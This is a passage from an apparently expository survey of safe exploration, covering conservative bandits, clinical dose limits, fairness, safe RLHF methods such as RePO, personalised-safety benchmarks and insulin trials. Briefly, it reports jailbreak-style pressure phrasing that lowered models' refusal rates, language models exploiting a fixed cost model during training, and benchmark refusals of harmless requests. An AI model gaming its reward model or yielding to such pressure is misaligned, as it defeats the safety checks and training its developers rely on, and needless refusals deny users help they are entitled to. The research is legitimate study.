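A floor on total benefit is usually cheaper. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study $K$ new treatments alongside an existing one with average benefit $\mu_0$, where the clinic tolerates a loss of at most a fraction α. The obvious plan is to use only the existing treatment until the accumulated allowance covers anything that could go wrong later. This multiplies regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 if α = 10% and $\mu_0$ = 0.5. Alternating between experiments and the existing treatment only adds a term of about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, apart from logarithms. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, because worst-case regret is at least

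$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0},\;\sqrt{\frac{KT}{16e+8}}\right\}.$$

With four new treatments and 10,000 patients, the second term is 28. The first term is 1.6 when α = 10% and 155 when α = 0.1%, so in this bound the floor matters only to a clinic that tolerates almost no loss. The bound holds even if the clinic checks the floor only once, at the end. Checking less often still helps in practice because it lets the clinic experiment early. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proves that the floor's effect on regret shrinks as checks become less frequent.

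If the baseline may already be optimal, halving α in the contextual algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues roughly doubles the bound on the number of patients who receive the baseline for safety. A floor for every decision is stricter. The algorithm in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* mixes a random action into the baseline action. The random part is at most $\alpha r_l/(S+r_h)$, where $r_l$ and $r_h$ are the baseline's lowest and highest expected benefit and $S$ bounds the size of the weights. If the baseline always yields 0.5, $S$ = 1 and α = 10%, the random part is at most 3.3%.

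A clinic might prefer to cap its total loss against the existing treatment at a fixed amount, however many patients it treats. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), if an algorithm does this, its regret against the other treatments can grow in proportion to the number of patients. This is because the clinic observes the outcome of only one treatment for each patient. Wu and colleagues point out that if it could observe the outcomes of all treatments for everyone, it could meet such a cap with almost no extra regret.

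### Why the first patient needs a safe option

Before treating its first patient, the clinic has no data to rule out any cost model. An action is certain to meet the limit only if its cost is at most τ under every model the clinic considers possible. If no action passes this test, any action the clinic chooses for the first patient could break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for the per-decision problem.

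Strong prior bounds can take its place. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the bound on average toxicity at full dose does this. Their general formula gets that bound by multiplying the greatest possible lengths of the test-result and toxicity-weight vectors. If all test results and weights lie between 0 and 1, the product is the number of tests. With τ = 0.3 and the noise term of 0.245 from the earlier example, the first dose can be 0.3/2.245 = 0.13 with two tests, but only 0.03 with ten. Measuring more about each patient therefore lowers the starting dose, unless the clinic knows something else that limits toxicity.

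### Finer personalisation thins the data

Suppose a clinic gives a treatment to a group only if the 95% upper bound on the group's risk is at most 8%. It has records of 10,000 treated patients from one group and 100 from another, and the observed risk is 5% in both. By the normal approximation, the upper bound is

$$\hat p+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

That gives bounds of 5.4% for the larger group and 8.6% for the smaller one. Only the larger group gets the treatment, although the records contain no evidence that the smaller one is at greater risk. An exact calculation raises the smaller group's bound to about 10.2%.

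By the approximate formula, 143 patients with the same observed risk would be enough. But the group will never reach that number if the clinic withholds the treatment until it does. Even with 143 patients, a group whose true risk is 5% would pass only slightly more than half the time, because the observed risk could easily be higher.

Personalisation creates small groups. If a clinic splits 10,000 patients by six yes-or-no traits, it gets 64 groups averaging 156 patients, which is barely enough for a safety test. A seventh trait reduces the average to 78. Testing many groups also gives unsafe treatments more chances to pass. To keep the overall error probability at 5% across 64 groups, the clinic would need about 530 patients in each. By that standard, it can use only four traits, which make 16 groups averaging 625 patients. Because real groups are never equal in size, patients with rare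 combinations of traits lose access first.

### Remedies for small groups

The simplest remedy is to pool the two groups, which gives an upper bound of 5.4% for everyone. But the smaller group's data then have almost no effect on the bound applied to it. Even if all 100 of its patients had suffered an adverse event, the pooled bound would be only 6.3%, and the treatment would pass. Linear models also pool data, since every patient helps to estimate the same weights, and they can fail in the same way for the few patients who do not fit the pattern.

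A hierarchical model partially pools the groups' data. It treats their risks as related but different, and estimates from the data how much they vary. Suppose the clinic's knowledge of other groups counts as much as 200 additional patients with a 5% risk. The smaller group's bound is then about 7.1%, and it gets the treatment. If 10 of its 100 patients had suffered an adverse event, the bound would be 9.0% and the treatment would rightly fail. With 7 events, though, the treatment passes at 7.9%, while the group's own data give 11.2%. The model is right on average if the groups are similar, but its mistakes fall on unusual groups. The clinic also needs records from many groups, because two are too few to show how much risks vary.

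Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% for the smaller group reduces that group's bound to 7.8%. Its members get the treatment sooner, but the chance that the clinic approves something unsafe for them doubles.

The clinic can also collect the missing data deliberately. If the standard treatment has a known risk of 2%, the lottery rule lets 90% of the smaller group have the new treatment straight away, because 0.90 × 8.6% + 0.10 × 2% is just under 8%. The clinic would then need about 48 more patients to get the 43 missing results. Where a lottery is acceptable, this seems the best of the four remedies, because it doesn't rely on evidence from other people or relax the standard of proof for long. However, a larger fraction of the smaller group must be test subjects, and those who draw the new treatment may face a risk of up to 8.6%.

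### When one group's data affect another

More data from other people can make a group worse off even without a safety limit. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) compares a minority's regret when an upper-confidence algorithm serves everyone with its regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone. In an example inspired by driving directions, the minority's regret grows as $\sqrt T$ with the majority present and stays constant without it. In a slight variation of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority just as much. No algorithm can achieve the better of the two outcomes in every case. The harm in these examples comes from exploration, because the same policy is best for everyone.

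Explicit fairness constraints can also increase regret. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) propose that an algorithm must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still unsure which is which. Their algorithm for linear models follows this rule with regret that grows only polynomially with the number of features, but for some other kinds of model the rule makes worst-case regret exponentially higher.

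Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require similar people to have similar chances of each treatment. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a person with context $x$ gets the first of two treatments, the rule is

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

With $L$ = 2, two patients whose kidney scores are 0.50 and 0.55 can differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of getting a given treatment. The policy can't switch abruptly where one treatment becomes better than the other, so some patients near that point get the worse one. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the first treatment's advantage is the score minus 0.5. The rule then reduces the average benefit per patient by about 0.01 units, or 8% of the gain from always choosing the better treatment instead of tossing a coin.

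Learning the best policy of this kind is also slow, because the program has to find the right transition at every point along the boundary between the treatments. With $d$ context variables, regret over $T$ patients grows as $\sqrt T$ for $d$ up to 3 and as $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$ for larger $d$. For 10,000 patients, these rates are 100 for three variables, 464 for four and about 3,600 for ten, ignoring constants. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates when the distance between two people is the sum of their differences on each variable.

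This rule can conflict with a safety test. If patients in the smaller group from the earlier example have no chance of getting the treatment, patients in the larger group whose scores differ from theirs by only 0.05 can have at most a 10% chance of getting it, even though it passes the safety test for them.

A high-probability fairness guarantee can also disadvantage the larger group. Suppose a policy must keep the difference in risk between the groups below 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 10,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the margin of error for the difference is 3.6 points, so no policy passes even if the observed risks are identical. RobinHood, an algorithm by Metevier and colleagues (2019), guarantees user-defined fairness measures with high probability. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says that it is hard to scale to large datasets and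 may sacrifice a lot of performance for fairness. The grade-prediction algorithms described earlier lost only a little accuracy under such a guarantee, but they had 43,303 records and only two groups to compare.

Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that safety checks reduced exploration efficiency by 11.2% in planning health budgets for a region of Thailand. In their simulation, the chosen budget also reduced an index of health inequality from 0.243 to 0.187. The result has little bearing on treatment decisions, because a budget can be fairer between provinces or age groups without protecting any individual patient.

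### Whether to experiment on patients

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. People who object to exploring on patients argue that a doctor's duty is to the patient in the room, who is entitled to whatever treatment looks best. A safety limit doesn't answer this objection, because a patient who gets an inferior treatment within the limit has still lost something for the benefit of strangers. Consent can make this sacrifice legitimate, but only if the patient understands it and is free to refuse. A patient in septic shock can neither understand nor refuse, and even a healthy volunteer may struggle to judge a treatment rule that changes after every case.

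The opposing argument is that a clinic that refuses to experiment has as much to justify as one that does, because everyone who sees a doctor benefits from risks that earlier patients took. Suppose the standard treatment has an average benefit of 0.5 and 10,000 patients are still to come. If a new treatment would give 0.6, a clinic that never tries it forgoes 1,000 units of benefit. If it would give 0.4, a trial on 200 patients loses 20 units. Someone who did not know whether they would be among the first 200 patients or the other 9,800 would have good reason to choose the clinic that experiments.

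Medical research has a traditional compromise called equipoise, under which researchers may assign treatments at random as long as it is uncertain which is better. People disagree about whether the uncertainty that counts is the individual doctor's or the profession's. In the first section's two-dose example, the lower dose had a slightly better average, but the higher one could still have turned out much better. A doctor who goes by the averages would prefer the lower dose and so would not be in equipoise, while a profession that waits for convincing evidence would consider the question open. An upper-confidence rule explores in cases like this, so it is much easier to defend if the profession's uncertainty is the standard.

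Sometimes the clinic may not need to explore deliberately. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if patients' measured characteristics vary enough at random, a program that always picks the apparently best treatment does almost as well as any other, and the majority's harm to the minority nearly disappears. Their proof assumes linear rewards and no safety limit. Without that variety, such a program can settle permanently on an inferior treatment.

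A conservative default can also lead to deaths. Suppose the treatment withheld from the group of 100 has a true adverse-event risk of 5% and would save one patient in ten from dying of the disease. Among the next 1,000 such patients, the default prevents about 50 adverse events and leads to 100 avoidable deaths. The clinic's safety records would show no violations, because the constraint covers only the drug's toxicity.

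Defenders of caution can accept that omissions harm people and still argue that the harms of existing practice are familiar, while a new treatment may have harms that nobody thought to measure. A clinic that injures patients in an experiment may also lose the trust of the groups it knows least about. Medical researchers have mistreated some of these groups before, which gives them particular reason to insist on a high standard of proof. But if their members decline to take part more often than others do, the clinic will continue to have little data on them and will keep giving them the default treatment.

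Whoever chooses the cost measure already takes a side in this dispute. If a clinic counts the harm of untreated disease as a cost, giving no drug may exceed the limit τ. If standard care exceeds it too, the clinic has no safe action, and no algorithm can guarantee zero violations from the first patient. The clinic would then have to raise the limit, accept some violations or measure harm relative to standard care.

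## Language models with a safety limit for every prompt

Training a chatbot can take the same form as choosing a dose. The context is the prompt and anything known about the user. The action is the answer, the reward is the answer's helpfulness and the cost is its harmfulness. If each conversation has one question and one answer, this is a contextual bandit with an enormous number of actions, because a language model can combine tokens (words or parts of words) in so many ways. Some papers instead treat each token as an action in a Markov decision process, with the reward and cost given after the last token.

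A developer has one advantage over a clinic because harmful answers given during training go to a scoring program or to paid annotators, so no user has to see them. But the developer has to predict from the text alone whether an answer would harm someone, while a clinic can measure toxicity after each dose.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, annotators have to weigh one against the other themselves. For example, when someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

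In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to decide which answer in a pair was more helpful and, independently, which was more harmful. The annotators also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The comparisons train a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$. If $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability that people find answer $y$ more helpful than $y'$ is $\sigma(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))$. The cost model learns from comparisons of harmfulness in the same way, and also from the safety labels, through

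$$\Pr(\text{an annotator labels } y \text{ harmful}\mid x)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

A cost of 0 therefore means a 50% chance of a harmful label, a cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the limit they wanted, $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every answer to every prompt. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average:

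$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le\tau.$$

The Lagrangian method then adjusts a price λ on cost during training.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training data. The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points (the scale used to rank chess players), which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. Harmlessness ratings rose by 238 points, which corresponds to winning about 80%. The team also tried seven fixed weights on harmfulness, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable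 weight.

Some of the test prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, so the 2.45% may not hold for new kinds of attack.

### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost lets low costs on some prompts make up for high costs on others, as it did for the two groups of kidney patients. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2025). In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe.

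The cost scale makes the problem worse, because a limit on the average of $C$ lets a developer offset dangerous answers by making harmless ones even more cautious. By the cost model's formula, lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of a harmful label from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters. Yet this offsets a rise from 0 to 5 on another prompt, which increases the chance from 50% to 99.3%. A limit on the average probability of a harmful label would not allow this.

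Peng and colleagues observed this in training. They selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer. In the last training steps, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their own method.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

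That method, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, goes back to the limit that Dai and colleagues had relaxed:

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model may give.}$$

This limit covers every answer the model might sample, whereas many of the bandit algorithms limit only the expected cost of a randomly chosen action. RePO penalises only the excess $[C]_+$, as SCARED does for whole episodes. Negative costs count as zero and cannot offset positive ones, so the average excess can be zero only if every answer complies.

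The training problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,[C(x,y)]_+\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each update has four steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. For answers with a cost of at most 0, the update aims only for more helpfulness.
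3. For the others, it aims for helpfulness minus λ times cost, all divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on the same scale.
4. The penalty λ rises by a step size times the average excess, up to a fixed maximum.

With costs of −10 and 5, Safe RLHF uses the average of −2.5 and lowers λ. RePO uses the average excess of 2.5 and raises λ by 0.25 at the step size Peng and colleagues chose for Alpaca-7B. RePO never lowers λ, which could range from 1 to 15 for this model. When λ is 15, helpfulness has a sixteenth of the weight in updates on unsafe answers, before some fixed scaling factors are applied.

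Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, first for helpfulness and then for safety. The last two columns give the share of answers that the cost model and GPT-4o, respectively, classified as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
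| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF stayed well within the average limit on both models, yet the cost model scored 9% of its answers as unsafe on one and 23% on the other. RePO cut these shares to 4% and 9% without reducing helpfulness.

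These figures come from the same cost model that RePO trained against, so the GPT-4o column is better evidence. RePO still ranks first there, but with 28% and 31% of its answers rated unsafe. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation came from other test sets, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns.

The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven. On Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' publicly released first-round model, not the third-round model with 2.45% harmful answers. On Llama, they trained both methods themselves but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high. They attribute the difference in results to how RePO counts excess cost, which is plausible, but the Llama runs alone cannot establish it.

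RePO does not fully enforce the limit. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so an unsafe answer remains possible. Because λ is capped, enough helpfulness can also outweigh a small excess over the limit. The cost threshold of 0 is lenient, since it permits an answer with a 50% chance of being labelled harmful. To keep that chance below 5%, the threshold would have to be $\ln(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.9.

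### Methods since RePO

The average limit is still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard problem for testing a new algorithm on language models. Other recent work applies the limit to individual answers or focuses more on the worst ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be at least as low at every quantile: its median answer no more harmful than the reference's median answer, its worst 1% no more harmful than the reference's worst 1%, and so on. Because this is hard to optimise, their method, RAD, requires instead that

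$$\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big]_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$. They report safer answers than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, with competitive helpfulness.

The formula adds up only the improvements, so it doesn't by itself protect the worst answers. If costs fall by 10 in the best 90% of answers and rise by 20 in the worst 10%, the integral is 9, which satisfies any κ up to 9. Chittepu and colleagues also propose giving more weight to the upper quantiles, which makes this trade-off much harder. But the distribution still pools all prompts, so improvements on one topic can hide harm on another.

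*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an approach that treats each prompt separately. The approach maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of possible answers to each prompt. This discourages rare bad answers but sets no limit on them.

Two other methods avoid the complicated reinforcement learning stage. *SafeDPO* derives a formula for the best policy from the original safety objective, under mild assumptions, and trains the language model directly, without auxiliary networks. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from given answers.

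### The same answer for different users

Safe RLHF and RePO use a cost model that receives only the prompt and the answer. Two users who type the same question therefore share one context, even if they differ in something that affects their safety, such as kidney function. Even if RePO met its limit for every prompt, an answer could be harmless for most people who ask and dangerous for a few.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how long a person can go without food. The answer satisfies ordinary curiosity but could harm someone with anorexia. The paper's benchmark, U-SafeBench, contains 157 user profiles, mostly describing medical conditions and criminal records. It pairs these profiles with 1,507 instructions that are dangerous for the user described, and includes 429 further cases in which an instruction of this kind comes from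 someone for whom it is harmless. The model always receives the profile and should refuse only in the dangerous cases.

On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests and 18.4% of the harmless ones, so knowing the profile made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o refused 31.9%. The models were worst at recognising risks to physical health, and refused an average of 10.3% of those requests. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

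U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe. For someone with an eating disorder, a kind answer that leaves out the number and offers help would probably be better than a refusal. Some of the refusals it requires are also hard to defend. For example, it classes helping a person with depression buy cocktail ingredients as unsafe, which many adults with depression would find insulting.

Other benchmarks grade the quality of the answer. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios based on Reddit posts and synthetic examples. Each scenario has a version with only the question and a version that adds facts about the user, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. With these facts, the average score of six models rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, and every model improved, including GPT-4o. Part of the gain comes from the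 test's design, because one of its three criteria is how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model cannot reliably tailor its answer to circumstances it doesn't know.

The first experiment in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the answers fixed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile a professional had written. For highly vulnerable people, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose. A safety test that doesn't account for who is asking can therefore miss risks to the most vulnerable users. The size of the drop is uncertain,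 because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts.

In a second experiment, they added up to five personal facts to the question. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating.

A model that lacks important facts could ask for them, but few do. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, on questions about photographs. For instance, recommending a food in a picture may be dangerous if the user has a nut allergy. The models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases, and without the user's profile none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any domain. Versions with extended reasoning were no better at noticing that they needed more information. Every user in this benchmark has a high-risk profile, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot that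 always asked would annoy people who are not at risk.

Models can also fail when they have the information they need. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) scattered 10,088 facts about 100 invented people across simulated app data. Models in the price range suitable for personal assistants scored below 60% when they had to track changes, infer patterns or decide whether an action was permissible. They gave correct answers in all three repeated runs for fewer than 10% of the cases, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

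### Safety rules that vary by user or service

A developer could adapt the limit to the user in two ways. Writing $u$ for what is known about the user, the general form is

$$C(x,u,y)\le\tau(u).$$

Lowering only the threshold makes the chatbot more cautious overall. A service might allow a 5% chance of a harmful label for adults and 1% for children, which means thresholds of about −2.9 and −4.6. The lower threshold would not help with advice that is fine for adults but bad for children, such as a strict diet, if the cost model learned from labels written with adults in mind. The cost itself would have to depend on age. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, cites one model built for this purpose, YouthSafe, a safeguard for young users.

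Other methods leave the language model unchanged. *PSG-Agent* (2025) is a guardrail, a separate check on an AI agent, that uses the user's profile, so it can judge the same request differently for different people. A method from In and colleagues has the chatbot first write guidelines on what to avoid for a particular user, then use them when answering. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 83.5% of dangerous requests, up from 63.8%, and complied with more of the harmless ones. The average refusal rate for dangerous requests across 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and four of the models got worse.

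RAISE, the method that accompanies PENGUIN, decides which facts to ask the user for and when it has enough information to answer. It searches possible sequences of questions in advance to find which facts improve safety most. Wu and colleagues report that it raises safety scores by 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions per user. Its questions serve the same purpose as a test dose for a patient of unknown sensitivity, with much less risk. For photographs, Sun and colleagues' PRISM predicts from the input alone whether the model should ask before answering. Given one query that needs more information and one that does not, it ranks them correctly 97.8% of the time.

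Rules can also depend on the service. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical chatbot could weight the most harmful answers more heavily than a general assistant. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets the trade-off between reward and safety when the model answers rather than during training, so an operator might be able to change it without retraining. *HIPO* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning to make a model follow instructions in order of priority, which matters when a user's request conflicts with the operator's rules.

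### False claims and private information

U-SafeBench assumes that the user's profile is true, but a teenager can claim to be 30, and someone planning a crime can claim to be a novelist. An operator could let unverified claims tighten the safety limit but never loosen it, much as a clinic could let a program's estimates lower a maximum dose but not raise it. A real nurse would then get the same guarded answers about overdoses as everyone else unless the operator checked her credentials. The rule also wouldn't protect people who hide a risk, such as an eating disorder.

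*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) finds that harmless details remembered from earlier conversations can make a dangerous request look legitimate, even if the user has not lied. For example, if a user has often talked about gardening, a chatbot might assume that a question about poisons is about pests.

The facts that matter most for safety are often those people least want a company to store, such as a history of self-harm or a criminal record. Inferring a user's background from past chats, as In and colleagues suggest, spares the user from answering questions but may reveal a pregnancy or an illness that they chose not to mention. A wrong inference could also lead to refusals that the user cannot explain or correct. Kempermann and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Of the five facts that professionals considered most relevant to health advice, people ranked an average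 of 4.5 among the five they would be most likely to disclose. But people only ranked the facts, and they may disclose none of them in practice.

### Bandit guarantees that do not carry over

The bandit algorithms for per-decision constraints observe the actual cost after every action, so their confidence sets shrink around the truth. RePO instead uses predictions from a cost model that stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so more training cannot correct the cost model's errors. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of test answers correctly. Training can also steer the chatbot towards answers that the cost model gets wrong, because a harmful answer with a low predicted cost is not penalised. Peng and colleagues had to choose their scaling factors carefully to keep the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well.

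RePO adds no margin for uncertainty about cost. It treats an answer with a predicted cost of −0.1 as safe whether the prediction rests on thousands of similar examples or on none. An optimistic-pessimistic algorithm would reject the answer if there were no similar examples, but it relies on a valid confidence set, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a large neural network. RePO therefore has no regret bound and no proof that its answers stay within the true limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Wei (2026), who helped develop RePO, lists it among emerging directions and describes zero violations and slowly growing regret only for a different algorithm, Triple-Q.

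An action known to be safe is also hard to find. Refusing every prompt would meet the safety limit under most cost models, but a curt refusal may harm a suicidal person who has nowhere else to turn. Some bandit guarantees hold for any sequence of contexts, but only if the cost model is right for all of them, and users search for prompts on which a chatbot's safety training fails. When In and colleagues added a few words pressing the models to comply with dangerous requests, the average refusal rate fell from 21.3% to 13.5% with one wording and to 8.9% with another.

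The held-out safety test of a Seldonian algorithm transfers better because it does not require a correct model of the chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues' earlier method, HC-RLHF, uses such a test to put a high-confidence limit on expected cost. If the test relies on a cost model's scores, errors in that model can make the result wrong. A developer could instead have people judge a random sample of answers. If none of 300 is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the judgements are correct and future users ask similar questions. At a rate just under 1%, a service that gives a million answers a day could still produce almost 10,000 harmful ones daily.

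## Tests on patients and users

Most prospective trials of personalised dosing test something simpler than the algorithms in earlier sections. Researchers usually train a program on past records, stop its learning before the first patient arrives, and have a doctor approve every dose. Such a trial evaluates a fixed policy together with a doctor, so it does not show whether a program can safely explore on its own. Phone apps that send health messages are more likely to learn during the trial, because a badly chosen message does little harm.

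### Insulin doses in hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of reinforcement learning for dosing, reported in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They developed a system called RL-DITR using the records of 12,981 inpatients, then tested it on 16 hospital patients in Shanghai.

RL-DITR combines a patient model, which predicts how blood sugar will respond to insulin, with a policy that proposes doses. The policy learned by treating patients simulated by the model. Training rewarded readings in a healthy range and gave the lowest possible reward, −1, to any reading below 70 mg/dL. It also penalised doses that differed from those doctors had chosen.

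These penalties discourage harm but set no limit on it. The policy has no threshold τ and no confidence set, and its range of 1 to 40 units per dose is too wide to protect most patients. The patient model's predictions were also off by about 40 mg/dL on average, so a patient with a predicted reading of 100 could easily be at 60.

In the trial, doctors therefore provided the main protection by confirming or rejecting the doses twice a day. They adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Patients ate standard meals, had no scheduled exercise and stayed in the trial for up to five days. Between the first and last 24 hours, average blood sugar fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and the share of time it was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. The share of time below 70 mg/dL stayed just above 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

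The trial had no control group. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors' usual adjustments would lower blood sugar by about 45 mg/dL. They observed the same fall with RL-DITR, so there is no reason to think the program did better than ordinary hospital care.

Several of the same researchers also ran a randomised trial of an insulin program in three Chinese hospitals. Ying, Fan and colleagues assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes either to the program or to endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, 2025). They say the program is based on artificial intelligence but do not describe it as reinforcement learning, so this is not a randomised test of RL-DITR.

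Over five days, patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a result up to 6 points worse, so the program passed. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was about the same in both groups (3.3% and 3.1%), and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

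Doctors reviewed the program's doses every morning and adopted 752 of 760, so the average results mostly reflect the program's choices. But whether the program alone would have caused rare harm could depend on the eight doses that doctors did not adopt. For example, a single tenfold overdose could kill a patient while barely changing the group's average.

An acceptance rate of 98.9% could mean that the program rarely makes mistakes or that doctors stopped checking carefully. Researchers could find out which is true by mixing deliberately wrong doses into a simulated ward round and counting how many the doctors catch.

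### Limits on how fast a dose can change

Other insulin programs limit the dose before a doctor sees it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control*, tested one called AP-A on adults with type 2 diabetes in Beijing. AP-A is not reinforcement learning. It predicts the effect of the next dose and optimises that dose alone, without learning a policy from rewards. Peking University People's Hospital's *Protocol and statistical analysis plan supplements for the randomized clinical trial* describes how it works:

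1. A Gaussian process, fitted to earlier meals, doses and readings, predicts blood sugar every 15 minutes for two hours after a meal.
2. For each dose it considers, the program simulates 1,000 blood-sugar curves and calculates an average cost. Readings below the target cost more than readings equally far above it.
3. It looks for the dose with the lowest cost, within 3 units of the last dose for the same meal and below a fixed maximum.
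4. It subtracts an allowance for earlier insulin that is still active.
5. A doctor approves or overrides the result.

Like SafeOpt, AP-A uses Bayesian optimisation, but it tries out doses on simulated curves instead of on the patient. The 3-unit cap also protects the patient from a sudden overdose when the Gaussian process is wrong, but not from a gradual one. A dinner dose of 8 units could reach 20 in four days, and only the fixed maximum and the doctor would stop it rising further.

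The cap also applies to reductions. If a patient who usually needs 12 units feels ill and needs only 4, the search can't go below 9. Unless enough earlier insulin is still active, the doctor has to notice the problem and override the dose.

Liu and colleagues randomised 119 patients. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 72.4% of the time with AP-A and 71.2% with doctors alone. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −6.0 to 10.9 percentage points, entirely above the accepted limit of −7.5.

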